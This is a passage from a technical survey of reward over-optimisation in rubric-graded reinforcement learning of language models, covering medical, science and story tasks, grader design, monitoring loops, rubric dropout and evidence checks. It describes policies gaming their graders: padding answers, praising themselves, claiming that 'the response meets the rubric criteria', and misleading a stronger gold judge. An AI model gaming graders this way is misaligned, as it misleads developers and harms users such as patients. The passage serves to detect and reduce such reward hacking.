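One possible reason is that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for containing something. Among the nearly 13,000 criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that reward an answer for being correct or for leaving something out carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which are about the easiest thing to add to a medical answer.

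This explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by training on rubrics with different weights. Their judges had no rubric but still weren't neutral, because the prompt made conciseness one of the five qualities and based factual correctness on the number of false claims, not their share. It also told them to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Answers grew longer during training and contained more false claims, but meeting more of the "contains something" criteria was not associated with a higher share of false claims. Longer answers therefore explain part of the fall in factual correctness. A reader who wanted a thorough answer might be less critical, though a single false claim can harm a patient even if the rest of the answer is true.

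The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where it affected 33% of the prompts with a clear winner both ways. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this with HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and on leaving things out. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, so the rubrics can't explain why judges who didn't see them lowered its overall rating by only 0.24 points. A better explanation may be that the answers grew less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

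### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal in clinical consultation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the policy's answers to HealthBench questions two scores. *Coverage* was the score on criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* was the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on for whole classes of conversation and that were not used in training. One such criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

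Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same model judged both, so the difference comes from the criteria. A developer who looked only at coverage would have called the training a success. One trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

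Two judges also compared the answers without any rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained policy, leaving out ties:

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The pattern held in medicine but not in dialogue or writing, where both judges preferred the trained policy. In writing, a separate appropriateness score based on four general criteria also rose by 16 points, though the paper does not settle why. Training on a summed rubric can therefore improve writing, at least as judged by other language models.

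In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely, apparently because they valued completeness differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the longer answers even when they failed its separate check for repetition and unhelpful material. Of the trained policy's answers that it preferred, at most 1% passed this check, compared with 35 to 42% of the untrained policy's answers. Neither judge was necessarily wrong, and a developer has to decide how much extra length to accept for a more complete answer.

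Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing criteria, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding the criteria up. In a sum, several easy points can make up for one missed decision, as in the sodium bicarbonate example. The paper tests this by changing how the criteria count while leaving their wording alone:

| Reward | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 54.1 |
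| Ordinary sum of criteria | 26.0 |
| Ordinary sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |
| Ordinary sum, with one criterion added | 34.2 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and using an overall score recovered slightly more, so summing the criteria is clearly part of the problem. Missing criteria also matter, because adding one criterion to the ordinary sum helped about as much as grouping. The added criterion required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The paper's own method, which groups and rewrites the criteria, reached 43.1 with the added criterion, still 11 points below the untrained policy.

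### Close agreement with a stronger judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful a judge's agreement with a stronger judge is in training. The stronger "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned to imitate those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, in most cases after training on the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Each smaller judge then supplied the rewards for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, over up to 1,200 updates. Many of the judges were about the same size as the policies, but they were not zero-shot graders because they had been fine-tuned.

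The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement on the scale used here:

| Smaller judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
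| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement led to over-optimisation, while the one with the lowest produced policies whose scores from the gold judge kept rising. Small differences in agreement on existing answers poorly predicted training results. How a judge reached its scores mattered more, and judges that learned to reason at greater length generally produced policies with higher gold scores.

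However, the trained policies also came to mislead the gold judge, so their high scores were not evidence of good answers. A developer who used the gold judge's scores to calculate the performance gap recovered would have counted these runs as the most successful. The same caution applies to Ye and Benton's ceilings, because the expert model that measured those gains also supplied the rewards.

### What better graders and wider rubrics can fix

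Stronger graders did reduce the damage. In Scale AI's medical runs, the overall rating without a rubric fell by about 2.3 points when GPT-4o-mini was the training grader and by about 1 point when GPT-OSS-120B was. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. A more accurate grader is therefore worth having, but even in the science run with the stronger grader, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric. Gupta and Joshi likewise write in their survey that a better judge corrects mistakes in applying a rubric but not mistakes in the rubric itself.

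Another reply is that reference panels are about as reliable as people. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel of three models with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 verdicts in each field. The models had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range other studies report for agreement between human graders. Agreement with the experts was similar when all three models rejected a criterion, with a macro-F1 of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science.

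That is good evidence that the panel can apply a given criterion about as well as a person can, but it doesn't show that the criteria are right, since the experts graded against the same ones. The test also used different rubrics, and its answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies trained to satisfy a grader. GPT-OSS-120B did as well as the panel, so on this test the panel was no stronger than the better of the two training graders.

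Average agreement can also hide weak areas. On HealthBench's test of graders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 overall, close to the physicians' 0.65. On the criteria for complex responses, it scored 0.45, while the physicians scored 0.57.

A grader that matches the human level of agreement may also be less reliable than that agreement suggests. Physicians disagree partly for individual reasons, and averaging several physicians' grades reduces those differences. But a model repeats its mistakes each time it grades, and other models often share them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which better ways of combining judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out errors that their panel shares with the training graders.

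The most practical response is to widen the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that this can work: an added criterion raised appropriateness by 8 points without lowering coverage. But the training judge applied the criterion badly. It failed 54% of the untrained policy's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 52% of a sample of those failures unwarranted. Deleting each answer's key sentence raised the failure rate only to 57%, while inserting terms from the rubric instead raised it to 82%. The criterion therefore discouraged padding but did little to protect the most important advice.

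Widening a rubric therefore fixes some of its omissions but introduces grading errors. A grader can check whether an answer mentions running water by reading the answer, but checking that every statement is true requires knowledge of the facts. A policy-sized grader may mark as true the same false statements that the policy writes. A rubric also can't list every way an answer might mislead, so a wider rubric still needs an outside check.

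### Checking the rubric and the expert

A developer can find some faults before training by editing existing answers and grading them again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical cases, using the ordinary summed reward:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
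| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Recommending a risky test or deleting the key advice changed the reward no more than rewording did, although rewording changed nothing important. An empty mention added 7 points. A developer who saw this table would have good reason to revise the reward before starting a long run.

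After some training, the developer needs a second evaluation with different criteria. The trained and untrained policies answer the same new prompts, and judges compare the answers in both orders without seeing the training rubric. Someone who didn't write that rubric should write the judges' instructions, which may otherwise leave out the same things. The judges should rate separate qualities as well as overall preference, because the separate ratings show which qualities got worse during training. For stories, where the grading prompt has no rubric to remove, the second prompt could describe what a reader of the magazine would enjoy instead of one critic's taste.

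It helps to also run the comparison with a stronger judge that uses the rubric. If that judge's results show no improvement, the training grader is probably misapplying the rubric, and a better grader may solve the problem. If they show an improvement where results from judges without the rubric show a decline, a better grader is unlikely to be enough, and the developer should look at the criteria and how they combine into a score.

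The judges should come from a different model family than the training grader. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores from Doubao-lite, a relative of the training grader, showed the medical policies gaining 17.7 points in coverage and losing 8.2 in appropriateness, while scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a gain of 5.5 and a loss of 28.1. Two outside families are better than one, and the developer should read their results separately, since an average would have hidden the difference between them in science.

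Outside judges can still fail in the same way, and Liu and colleagues warn against relying on any single judge or benchmark. They discovered that their policies had misled the gold judge when they read the outputs, a check that takes little effort and no statistics. To get an estimate, a developer can have the human expert compare 50 randomly chosen pairs, without the rubric and without knowing which policy wrote which answer. At ten minutes per answer, this takes about 17 hours. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so 50 pairs would very probably detect a preference as strong as the 78% in Scale AI's medical run but could easily miss one of 57%. If the expert has time for more, they can compare pairs on which the judges with and without the rubric disagree, which are the most useful for finding what the rubric lacks. The developer should keep those pairs out of the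 estimate because they are not a random sample.

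## Detecting over-optimisation and improving the grader

Once training has started, a developer can use expert scores for the policy's latest outputs to check whether training is still helping, and use the critiques that come with those scores to build a better grader. Ye and Benton designed a loop that uses the same grades for both purposes.

### The monitoring loop

With prompted graders, the loop has four steps:

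1. The current policy writes fresh outputs, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. The developer turns this feedback into several candidate grading prompts (20 for stories, 10 for plans), measures how well each one's scores correlate with the expert's, and averages the scores of the best three.
3. The policy trains on those scores for 50 updates.
4. The expert scores about 100 new outputs. If their average has fallen by less than one standard deviation since the last check, the developer goes back to step 3. If it has fallen by more, the developer goes back to step 1 and revises the grader.

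Every grade is saved for use in later rounds, so a grade from a check can also help choose the next grader.

The rule in step 4 makes sense only if it uses the standard deviation of the average, not of single scores. If single scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a rule that requires a 10-point fall is useless in a run that has gained only 3. The difference between two averages of 100 such scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A rule with that threshold detects a sudden 3-point fall 87% of the time, but it also raises a false alarm at about one check in six when the policy has merely levelled off. Revising the grader can take hundreds of grades, so it is worth collecting another 100 to confirm a fall first.

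Slow declines are harder to catch because the rule compares each check only with the previous one. If the expert's average falls by 1 point between checks, each check has only a 38% chance of triggering the rule. Comparing with the best earlier check avoids this problem, though the best of several noisy averages will usually be a little too high. Using the same topics at every check reduces the standard error from 1.4 points to 1.0 if topics account for half of the variance in scores.

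Most of the expert's time goes into checking the policy and choosing graders. Writing a rubric takes only 10 graded outputs, but measuring the candidate graders' correlations takes 800 or more, and each check of the policy adds another 100.

Ye and Benton check for over-optimisation frequently because they found it hard to reverse. After 350 updates against the first grader, they collected new feedback and wrote new grading prompts, but these generally agreed with the expert less than the original prompts had at the start. Their measurements suggest that the policy's outputs had become harder for the grader to judge. In the plan task, the grader's correlation with the expert fell more suddenly, and revising the grader often did little to raise it. A developer who saves the policy at every check can instead return to the version before the fall, which usually means losing only 50 updates.

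### Watching a stronger judge

When a human expert is too slow for frequent checks, a stronger model can do some of them. Every 20 updates in their rubric dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues graded the same answers with both the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every reward.

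Yang and colleagues tracked the *overclaim fraction*, which is the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects, and the gap between the two judges' scores. In the medical run with Qwen3-8B, the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. They advise against interpreting the size of the gap, because one judge may be more generous. Instead, they look for the stronger judge's score falling while the training judge's score rises, which a constant difference in generosity can't cause. The gap alone is a poor signal for when to stop training, because it also widens when both scores are rising and the training judge's rises faster.

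The overclaim fraction adds little to the gap as a warning of over-optimisation. The training judge almost never rejected a criterion that the stronger judge passed, so the two measures were nearly equal (37.3% and 37.2 points in the science run with Qwen3-8B). The overclaim fraction is useful for showing which criteria the policy has learned to satisfy only in appearance.

Neither measure helps if the stronger judge's errors grow as the policy changes, as happened to the gold judge in the study by Liu and colleagues. The human expert still needs to do some checks.

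A fixed stopping point is no substitute for checks, because over-optimisation can begin at very different points in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added a bonus for one known trick, such as praising one's own answer, to an ordinary grader's score. Qwen3-4B learned the trick in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from update 68 to update 478. Tricks that were more common in good answers early in training tended to take over sooner, though with only six runs this pattern is only suggestive. A bonus for something that good answers tend to contain hardly lowers the grader's correlation with the expert, so checking that correlation could miss the problem.

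Developers may be able to find some of these weaknesses before training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) use how often the starting policy produces each kind of bad output, and how often the grader accepts it, to predict which grading error the policy will exploit first.

### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalisation gap*, a signal that needs only the policy and the rubric. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't. Their exploitation rate, by contrast, needs verdicts from three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint.

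At each checkpoint, the policy writes $K = 10$ answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then calculates how probable each answer is under the same policy, once with the rubric and once without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token and $D$ is the set of prompts, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|D|\,K} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \left[\ell_{\text{without}}(o_{x,j}) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o_{x,j})\right]$$

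where $o_{x,j}$ is the $j$-th answer to prompt $x$. Suppose an answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.60 with the rubric and −0.85 without it. This answer contributes −0.25, which means that removing the rubric makes a typical token about 78% as likely. On average the gap is zero or negative. As it approaches zero, the policy is learning to write unprompted what it would have written with the rubric in view.

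In the four main runs, the gap had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference panel's reward during training. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the panel reward's peak, while the training grader's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

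Three policies of different sizes, trained on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, gave similar results. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, the gap and the panel's reward peaked at the same checkpoint, and for the 32-billion-parameter policy they peaked 75 updates apart. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward. Both losses are small, so these runs were not a very demanding test of a stopping rule.

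The gap could narrow because the answers written with the rubric were getting worse, so Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's scores for those answers in the two runs with the weak grader. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't explain the narrowing either, because answers grew most under the weak grader, where the gap stopped narrowing or reversed.

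The gap does not measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger grader, it kept narrowing until the final checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have kept training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy on 78% of prompts. The gap also depends on how the policy interprets the rubric. If the policy misreads a criterion, its answers with the rubric will contain the same mistake.

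It is also unclear how well the method would work for stories. A developer could put the paragraph about the expert's taste in the policy's instructions, but a small model may not write much better stories after reading it. The medical policy had much more to learn from, because its rubrics listed most of what an answer needed. Before training, it scored 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions, which is higher than the trained policy ever scored without the rubric.

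### Rubrics and worked examples

Monitoring limits the damage but does not make the grader any better. Ye and Benton compare several ways to improve it. In the table, "times fewer" compares the number of expert grades with the number used to train directly on the expert's scores:

| Grader | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert grades | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
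| Expert's prompt, unchanged | 8% | Checks only | 39% | Checks only |
| Rubrics from expert feedback | Up to 35% | About 3,000 (50 times fewer) | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Graded examples for each task | About 35% | About 5,000 | No improvement | |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, smallest setting | About 80% | 3,000, then 1,500 per round (20 times fewer) | 100% | 3,000, then 1,500 per round (10 times fewer) |
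| Fine-tuned on critiques, largest setting | 100% | 20,000, then 10,000 per round (3 times fewer) | 100% | 6,000, then 3,000 per round |

To write a rubric, the expert model reads ten outputs, along with the critiques and scores that it and the policy-sized grader gave them. It looks for things the weaker grader misses or weights wrongly and turns them into criteria worth 100 points in total. Its instructions stress relative differences between stories.

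For stories, this raised the recovered share from 8% to as much as 35%, or from about 3 points to about 14. Almost all the gain came with the first revision. In later rounds the grader gave the policy's stories nearly full marks, which left GRPO little to learn from. Ye and Benton think prompt changes become less and less effective at correcting the grader once the policy has trained against it.

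Rubrics did not help Haiku 4.5. They recovered about 35% of the gap in the plan task, compared with 39% for the plain prompt. This difference is less than one point in the expert's score. A stronger model may already understand the expert's prompt well enough that more detailed instructions add little.

Ye and Benton also tried having the expert critique random outputs, outputs whose scores varied most when the small grader regraded them, or outputs on which the two graders disagreed most. None of the three methods gave better agreement than the others, and two prompts written from the same outputs differed more in agreement than the methods' averages did. Random selection is therefore the sensible default, especially since the same grades can then also estimate the policy's average score.

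Worked examples were less reliable than rubrics. Ye and Benton put five outputs with the expert's full critiques into the grading prompt. Policies over-optimised against these prompts sooner than against rubrics, even when the initial correlation was high. New examples did little to raise the correlation after the first round. A rubric at least gives the grader rules it can apply to the unfamiliar stories that training produces.

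For stories, examples worked better when each topic had its own. With two graded stories per topic, replaced in every round, training recovered about 35% of the gap, and each replacement raised the correlation. Recent examples on the same topic gave the grader a closer comparison for each new story. With 500 topics, though, every round takes 1,000 expert grades. Ye and Benton did not check for over-optimisation during these runs, one of which was the run whose reward collapsed at around update 700.

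### Fine-tuning on critiques

Fine-tuning changes the grader's weights instead of its prompt. The grader first learns to reproduce the expert's complete critiques and scores for the starting policy's outputs. Every few hundred policy updates, the expert grades fresh outputs, the grader trains on those grades too, and the policy continues training from where it was. These graders were robust enough that Ye and Benton retrained them at fixed intervals and did not need to check every 50 policy updates whether retraining was due.

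In the story task, the smallest setting and a middle setting with three times as many grades each recovered about 80% of the gap. Both fell short of the largest setting mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, which a different training configuration might have prevented. For Haiku 4.5, even the smallest setting recovered the full gap.

A small amount of fine-tuning can make the grader worse. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a small number of critiques, its grades correlated less with the expert's than the unchanged model's did. The correlation rose well above the unchanged model's only with more critiques and more passes through them. Ye and Benton recommend starting with at least a few thousand grades. Perhaps the model starts to imitate the expert's writing style before it learns to judge as the expert does, but they didn't test this.

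The expert may not need to give scores. In another method, the grader reads the expert's critique of an output and writes its own critique and score. The developer discards any responses that mention the expert's critique and fine-tunes the grader on the rest, without showing it the expert's critique. This closed about 80% of the gap with 3,000 initial grades, and it worked just as well without the expert's scores. That would suit a human expert who can explain what is wrong with a story but finds it hard to use a scale of 0 to 100 consistently. But a human's comments will probably be shorter than Opus 4.1's, so the grader may learn less from each one.

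Ye and Benton also trained a version of the grader to predict only the expert's score, without a critique, and it worked badly even with as much data as the largest setting. Each round of fresh grades sharply raised its correlation with the expert on the current policy's outputs, but over-optimisation began within 200 updates every time. A developer who measured the correlation just after a round would have wrongly concluded that the grader was good.

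One explanation is that a score doesn't show what the expert liked. If the better stories in the sample also have longer sentences, the grader can predict their scores from sentence length, and the policy can then learn to write long sentences. A critique that praises the dialogue makes this mistake less likely. But the score-only grader also gave its scores without writing a critique first, so the comparison changed two things. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, judges that answered without reasoning led to over-optimisation despite close agreement with the gold judge, which suggests that writing a critique before scoring matters too.

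In another experiment, Ye and Benton used the fine-tuned grader from each round to train a new policy from the beginning. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the starting policy's. After several hundred updates, the second- and third-round graders agreed with the expert more closely than the first-round grader, which had been trained only on the starting policy's outputs. The later graders also recovered the full gap, while the first-round grader did not. Fresh grades of a partly trained policy's outputs therefore improved the grader in a way that a test on the starting policy's outputs could not detect.

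### Dropping criteria at random

If a developer has a checklist but few expert grades, changing how the reward uses the checklist takes almost no extra work or computation. In rubric dropout, Yang and colleagues leave out a random share of the criteria at each update, always keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. All the answers to a prompt lose the same criteria because GRPO compares their scores with each other. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so dropout adds no calls.

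Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 6 points spread evenly over six criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both leads shrink to 3 points on average, but the first disappears in half of the updates and the second in only one in 64. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes tricks aimed at a single criterion harder to learn, though they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. GRPO's reward scaling may also contribute. When the criterion that separates most of the answers is left out, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the differences on the remaining criteria, so the policy learns more from them.

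The table shows the stronger judge's average score between updates 400 and 600:

| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in most cases, by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it hardly changed the peak scores and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. In science, Qwen3-8B fell 21.5 points from its peak by update 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Dropout is therefore of little use to a developer who stops training at the peak, but it gives one who rarely checks the scores more time to notice the decline.

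For Qwen3-8B in medicine, dropout rates from 20 to 50% did at least as well as no dropout, and 60% did slightly worse. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most did worse than ordinary training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra weight puts more pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward clear organisation, 50% dropout removes all three only an eighth of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to half, and it gave better scores than ordinary dropout in both subjects at every model size, though each condition had only one run. Dropout needs a list of criteria, so it doesn't apply to a grader that gives one overall score.

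### Requiring evidence for credit

Policies can also earn credit by claiming to have met a criterion. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a policy that did this for a physics derivation. The policy wrote that the derivation was complete and that "the response meets the rubric criteria", and Qwen3-32B gave it full marks. Another policy's answer, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

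The first policy had started by imitating answers that a teacher model wrote while seeing the rubric, while the second had learned from the teacher's token probabilities on the policy's own outputs. After 600 updates of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers and told it not to give credit for mere claims. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

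The same judge could therefore detect the trick once its prompt mentioned it. Such an instruction would be an obvious addition to a training prompt, but Wang and colleagues used it only for evaluation. For their main results, they used a stricter method. GPT-4o-mini had to quote the text that satisfied each content-based criterion, and they checked that the quotation appeared in the answer.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, make evidence part of the training reward. The judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports that content. The credit is the lowest of the three:

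$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

In one experiment, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, removing everything the criterion required but keeping the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed general statements instead, GPT-4o-mini passed 93.1% and GPT-5.4-mini passed 95.0%. A developer can run this test on a policy-sized grader before training, without any expert grades.

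The evidence checks helped training only modestly. Removing them lowered a 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy score on HealthBench Hard by 1.22 points, from 13.02, and a related model's score on questions about dental X-rays by 2.59 points, from 26.35. Fan and Yoon also revised the rubric and its weights during training, and removing both kinds of revision lowered the scores more, by 3.17 and 4.40 points. They accepted a new wording only if it made the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on separate answers and a second review found that its meaning had not changed. Each result comes from a single run.

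Quotations are most useful for criteria that require something to be present, such as a sentence telling a patient to call an ambulance. A grader can't quote the absence of clichés. A quoted sentence may also be false, even if the grader copied it correctly.

### A team with 3,000 expert grades

Suppose a team is training an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories and can afford 3,000 grades from a human editor. If each story takes ten minutes to grade, including a short critique, that is 500 hours. The team also assumes that its task behaves like Ye and Benton's and that its first training run will peak after 200 updates. It takes the sizes of the validation set and the regular checks from Ye and Benton, and chooses the other amounts itself.

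Spending all 3,000 grades on an initial round of fine-tuning would be risky. It would pay for the first step of the smallest setting that worked, but leave nothing for checks or for fresh grades from the partly trained policy. The team can divide the grades like this instead:

| Use | Expert grades |
|---|---|
| Choosing a grader (16 stories on each of 50 topics) | 800 |
| Critiques for writing rubrics | 100 |
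| Five checks in the first training run | 500 |
| Fresh stories from the best saved policy | 1,000 |
| Five checks in the second run | 500 |
| Blind comparison of 50 pairs of stories | 100 |
| **Total** | **3,000** |

The team writes 20 rubrics from the first critiques, tests them and the plain prompt on the 800 stories, and trains with the best three. If the assumption about timing holds, the editor's scores rise at the first four checks and fall at the fifth, so the team returns to the policy saved after 200 updates.

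Another set of rubrics would probably add little, since almost all of the gain in the story task came from the first revision. But the team now has 1,400 critiques. It collects another 1,000 on stories from the saved policy, sets aside 400 of these as a test, on 25 topics used for nothing else, and fine-tunes the grader on the remaining 2,000 critiques. The smallest setting that worked used 3,000, so the grader might end up worse than before. If the fine-tuned grader doesn't clearly beat the rubrics on the 400 test stories, the team should stop and keep the saved policy. If it does, training can resume with a check every 100 updates, because even a clear win on the test doesn't show how long the grader will remain reliable.

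If the results resemble Ye and Benton's, the rubrics will recover up to 35% of the gap. Nobody has measured what 2,000 critiques would add. The plain prompt did just as well as the rubrics with Haiku 4.5, so if the policy is that strong, the team could skip the rubrics and use most of those grades for fine-tuning.

The team should also consider whether the editor has time to give more grades. In the story task, the smallest fine-tuning setting recovered about 80% of the gap with roughly 7,500 grades. The extra 4,500 grades would take the editor another 750 hours but could more than double the improvement.
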